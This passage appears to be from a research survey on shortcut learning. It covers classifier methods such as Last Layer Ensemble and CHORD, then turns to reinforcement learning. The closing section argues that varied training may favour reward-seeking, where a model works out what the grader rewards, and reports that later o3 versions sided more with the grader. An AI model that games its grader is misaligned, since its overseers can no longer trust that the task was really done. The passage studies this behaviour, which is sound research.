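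In this model, neutralising another shortcut never lowers worst-case accuracy, and the Group DRO results agree with that. Results were similar for photographs of birds with a misleading background and a watermark. Neutralising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Neutralising both shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. CutMix doesn't fit this account, because it also lowered accuracy when both cues were misleading, but it doesn't specifically neutralise either shortcut.

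The camera-trace study seems to contradict the Whac-A-Mole result, since a layer trained to hide compression settings also made the camera's manufacturer harder to identify. This is likely because networks detect both from the same faint pixel patterns, so becoming less sensitive to one makes them less sensitive to the other. The background and the cow beside the car in the Whac-A-Mole study don't share patterns in this way. The camera-trace study also measured what a classifier could read from the embeddings, while Whac-A-Mole measured how often the network was wrong. Whether removing one shortcut reduces or increases reliance on another probably depends on whether the network detects them in the same way.

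Li and colleagues' remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, did best when both cues were misleading. It trains a separate final layer for each kind of augmentation, such as changed backgrounds, and another component that estimates which layers suit a given image. It needs a complete list of the shortcuts but no labels for individual images.

### Shortcuts that nobody has listed

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of detection and repair methods, points out that the usual tests mainly confirm that a model avoids known shortcuts and don't show that it uses meaningful features instead. It adds that researchers rarely compare similar methods, and that it is still unclear how to deal with shortcuts when one group trains a large general model and another adapts it.

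As with the stars and moons, several rules can fit the training data, and the data alone can't show which one is intended. Methods for unknown shortcuts therefore need another source of information.

CHORD, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, developed, uses several encoders trained in different ways. The reasoning is that a shortcut one encoder mixes up with other features may stand out clearly in another. It works in three steps:

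1. Each encoder splits every class into typical examples and outliers, which lie closer to the centre of another class.
2. A simple transformation of the original model's features reduces the difference between the two groups. If an outlier then moves back to its own class, CHORD treats it as a likely exception to the shortcut.
3. CHORD retrains the model's final layer with more weight on these exceptions.

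Among the compared methods that don't need labelled shortcuts, this one had the highest accuracy for the worst-affected group on four standard benchmarks. It needs data that contains exceptions, such as a few water birds on land, and an original model that has learned something about the birds as well as the backgrounds. It also needs class labels, which self-supervised training is meant to avoid.

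Alavi looks for shortcuts in the model's mistakes instead. One model describes the images that the network gets wrong and those it classifies confidently, and a language model uses the differences to suggest what to edit, such as the background. With exact, ready-made edits, accuracy on the worst-affected bird images rose from 74.1% to 93.5%. With edits from an image generator, it reached only 80.0%. Finding the shortcut was easier than making the edits, since only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the kind of background.

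### Varied training and reward-seeking

In reinforcement learning, more varied training may encourage one shortcut while discouraging others. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for how traits spread during training. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in every environment. One such strategy is to work out what earns the reward and do that.

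Suppose training strengthens successful strategies 10,000 times in total. With 10 kinds of task, a habit that works on only one kind is strengthened about 1,000 times. With 1,000 kinds, it is strengthened about 10 times. Looking for what the grader rewards could work on every kind, so in principle training could strengthen that strategy 10,000 times in either case. A general ability to solve the tasks properly would also benefit from variety, so training on varied tasks wouldn't necessarily favor reward-seeking over that ability.

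An earlier toy model, in *Physics of RL*, led to a similar hypothesis that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, even when it is very unlikely at the start. The rarer it is at first, the more variety this takes, and the boundary is roughly a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales.

This is consistent with the results on more varied images, where new backgrounds help because they break the link between the cow and the grass. Adding tasks can't break the link between reward and success in training, because every task has a reward. Varied training can still help if the graders make different mistakes, since exploiting one grader's mistakes then fails with another, but it doesn't protect against a model that identifies the grader and adapts to it. Højmark and colleagues found that later versions of o3 sided more with the grader, which is consistent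 with the prediction but doesn't test it, because the four versions came from different stages of a single run.
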